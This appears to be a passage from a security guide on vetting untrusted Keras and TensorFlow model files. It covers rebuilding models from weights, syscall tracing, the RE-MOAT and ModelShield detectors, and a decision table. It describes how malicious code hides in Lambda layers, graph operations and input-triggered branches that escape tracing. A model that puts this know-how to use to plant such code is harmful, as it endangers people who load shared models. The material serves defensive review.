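According to Keras' *Weights-only saving & loading*, the new architecture should match the one that produced the weights. Layers without weights don't affect the matching, so the built-in `Rescaling` layer can replace the Lambda layer. The `skip_mismatch` option should stay off here, because it makes Keras skip any layer whose weights have the wrong shape, which leaves that layer with its random starting values. For older models, Keras' *weights saving and loading* describes how Keras 2 can match layers by name or load weights directly from a SavedModel.

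Weights can load without an error even if the rebuilt model is wrong. An activation function has no weights, so the code above would also load them with `tanh` in place of `relu`, but the model would make different predictions. The user can check for such errors by comparing the model's outputs with the author's published results for the same inputs.

The weights file still needs the HDF5 checks for external data and oversized arrays. Its format also matters because, until January 2025, Keras could read pickle data from weights in NumPy's `.npz` format, a rarely used alternative to HDF5. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras fixed this almost a year after someone reported it to a bug bounty site, and did not publish a security advisory.

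Rebuilding is impossible, or too much work, in several situations:

- The file is a SavedModel exported only for prediction, with thousands of operations and no description of the original layers.
- A custom layer does essential work, and only the sender has its code.
- A Lambda function is unreadable, so nobody can write a replacement.
- The model contains a `TFSMLayer`, whose computation exists only as a graph.

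For text models, the user also has to check and copy the word lists separately, because they aren't weights. Digregorio and colleagues also point out that a user who loads only the weights must still trust the code that defines the architecture. Loading only the weights doesn't protect a user who runs the sender's Python script without reading it.

### Recording what a model does

If rebuilding isn't possible, the reviewer can run the model on an isolated machine and trace its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. A tracer can detect a file being sent to a server whether the attacker used a Lambda function, a disguised name or a graph operation, because all three need the same system calls to send it.

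Much of what a tracer records has nothing to do with the model. Ali and Case note that one loading call can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from the framework, the graphics card software and other libraries. An earlier tool by Casey and colleagues looked for individual calls such as `socket`, which prepares a network connection. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were false positives. Digregorio and colleagues describe a harmless model that the tool flagged because an imported library had opened a socket. Two systems from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

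#### RE-MOAT and its list of expected actions

RE-MOAT, from Digregorio and colleagues, relies on the fact that models in the same framework behave very similarly when they load or make predictions. It works in four steps:

1. It starts the framework and its libraries before tracing begins.
2. It marks the moments just before and just after the call to `load_model` or `predict`, and records only the system calls in between.
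3. It translates each call into an action with a target, so that reading the model file and reading a password file count as different actions.
4. It reports any action that isn't on the list for that framework and phase.

The list for loading a Keras model permits reading from the Python installation, the model's folder and a few system files. It also allows printing to the terminal and running `uname`, a command that identifies the operating system. Writing to a file or connecting to a network is a violation. The researchers built their lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checking each new action by hand. They estimate that an analyst would need one or two working days to add another framework.

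RE-MOAT detected all 27 demonstrations of framework flaws, 26 of which were for Keras. It had no rules for particular flaws, and the researchers finished the lists before they tested any attacks. But the demonstrations covered only four goals: running code, leaking a file, revealing the user's IP address and gaining shell access. The result is strong evidence that RE-MOAT can detect these effects however an attacker causes them, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtler ones.

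For their scan of 77,974 Hugging Face files, the researchers turned safe mode off. Leaving it on would have blocked Lambda functions before they ran, and the traces would have looked clean. Manual checks confirmed all 23 of RE-MOAT's alerts, but the researchers didn't manually check the unflagged files, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. They also excluded 10,815 files, or 12% of those collected, because the models needed software that wasn't installed. Much of that group probably consists of models with custom code, which are often the ones that most need checking.

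#### ModelShield and its patterns of attack

ModelShield, by Ali and Case, looks for known sequences of harmful actions. It wraps the framework's loading and prediction functions so that each system call carries a tag for the model operation that caused it. Any threads or programs that the model starts inherit the tag. ModelShield then compares the tagged calls with 195 patterns.

One pattern is opening a private key, reading it, connecting to a remote address and sending data. ModelShield avoids linking unrelated events by checking details such as whether the connection and the sending use the same socket. It can also compare the number of bytes read with the number sent, allowing for the extra third that base64 encoding adds.

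ModelShield detected all four TensorAbuse models, which attack through TensorFlow's own operations. For the one that leaks a file, it recorded the model opening an SSH key, reading it and sending data to the test server. Some of its other labels are less convincing. It reported theft of hardware information when a model read `/proc/cpuinfo` and then made a connection, but RE-MOAT lists that read as normal for TensorFlow, so the connection is better evidence than the read.

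The median analysis took 12.3 seconds per model, about five times as long as ModelScan, and 90% of models took no more than 35.5 seconds. On the pickle-based PickleBall test set, ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
| The code needed missing software or Windows | 9 |
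| The code failed before doing anything | 4 |
| The file contained no malicious code | 1 |

After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected five of the nine files in the second row. Missing a file because it failed to run is a more serious limitation than missing one whose code did nothing harmful. ModelShield also detected only five of the eight malicious files that Ali and Case confirmed by hand in their 10,000-model test of static scanners. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

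#### A simple trace

A reviewer without either system can use `strace`, a standard Linux tool that records system calls. The script below runs the suspicious code, so it belongs only in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection and no real credentials:

```python
# run_model.py
import os, keras, numpy as np

keras.Sequential([keras.layers.Dense(1)]).predict(np.zeros((1, 1)))
os.path.exists("/mark-load")
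model = keras.models.load_model("copy.keras", safe_mode=False)
os.path.exists("/mark-predict")
model.predict(np.load("samples.npy"))
os.path.exists("/mark-end")
```

```
strace -f -e trace=%file,%network,%process -o trace.txt python3.10 run_model.py
```

The first prediction completes most of the framework's start-up work. The script looks up three nonexistent `/mark` paths, and these lookups leave entries in the trace that separate loading from prediction. Running the same script on a harmless model with similar layers gives a baseline. Attempted connections appear in the trace even when they fail, but code that waits for a server's reply may not run past that point.

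The trace should be run with the same Python version, Keras version and loading function that the model's users will have. ModelShield, for instance, opens SavedModels with `tf.saved_model.load`, so its trace wouldn't include a Lambda function stored in the Keras layer descriptions.

### Why dormant code escapes a trace

Harmful code that runs only on a certain date, machine or input does not appear in a trace unless the test meets that condition. ModelShield generates its own inputs, such as random images, so it is unlikely to trigger code that requires a specific input.

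Trying every input isn't feasible. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has this many versions:

```
28 × 28 = 784 pixels
256^784 ≈ 10^1888 possible pictures
```

Realistic inputs and longer tests make it more likely that malicious code that runs only under certain conditions will run during the test. If reading the file reveals the condition, the tester can set up the machine or input to meet it. Ali and Case recommend using static and runtime checks together.

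### Choosing what to do with a file

The table below shows whether to accept the file, rebuild the model, trace it in isolation or reject it, based on the findings from each inspection step.

| Step | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | A fresh copy still fails to parse | Reject |
| HDF5 weights | External data or implausible array sizes | Reject |
| Keras architecture | Only approved classes, functions and settings | Accept |
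| Keras architecture | A custom layer | Accept if a reviewer has approved its code and settings; otherwise reject |
| Embedded function | Readable mathematics | Rebuild, or accept if that is impractical |
| Embedded function | Readable, but a file path depends on the machine | Rebuild without the function, or trace |
| Embedded function | Partly unreadable | Rebuild if the author supplies the source; otherwise reject |
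| Embedded function or named reference | Starts programs, contacts servers or reads private files | Reject |
| SavedModel graph | Computation, with file access only to the package or the loader's own path | Accept |
| SavedModel graph | A file path that the user supplies, or approved custom operations | Trace |
| SavedModel graph | A network address, or a fixed path outside the package | Reject |
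| Scanner | An alert | Inspect the feature it names and use the matching row |
| Scanner | No issue | Keep the decision from the other rows |
| Trace | Unexpected file, network or program activity | Reject |
| Trace | Nothing unexpected | Accept only if a reviewer has read all the code |

One "reject" is enough to refuse the whole file, including its weights, because someone who added harmful code may have altered the weights too. The author may still explain the finding or supply a clean version. When both are possible, rebuilding is better than tracing because it removes the doubtful code, while a trace only samples its behaviour.

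#### A `.keras` file with a Lambda layer

The first example is `prices.keras`, which estimates house prices and has the three layers rebuilt earlier. Its HDF5 weights contain no external data and have normal sizes. The allowlist check reports only the Lambda layer. The layer's function has four instructions that divide the input by 2, and its defaults, closure and `arguments` are empty.

The table lists "rebuild" as the action for readable mathematics, and this model is easy to rebuild. The reviewer uses the `Rescaling` version, loads the weights and checks the predictions against five examples from the author's documentation. The predictions match, so the reviewer saves the rebuilt model as a new file and distributes that file. It loads with safe mode on, so recipients have no reason to turn safe mode off.

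#### A SavedModel that can write a file

The second example is the SavedModel directory `reviews`, whose model classifies customer reviews as positive or negative. It has no Keras layer descriptions. The graph fills a lookup table from a word list in the `assets` directory, and its checkpoint operations use the path that the loader supplies, both of which are acceptable.

The graph also has an `If` node that compares the review with a fixed sentence. When they match, it calls a function containing `WriteFile`, which writes "hello" to `/home/demo/notes.txt`. The reviewer runs the model on 1,000 ordinary reviews, and the trace shows no unexpected activity because none matches the sentence. When the reviewer runs the model again with that sentence as input, the trace shows the write.

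The reviewer rejects the file. The word is harmless, but a program that classifies reviews doesn't need to write to a user's home folder, and the sender could easily replace the word with something else. The reviewer can't readily rebuild the model because the directory doesn't describe the original layers, so they ask the author for the source code or a version without the branch.
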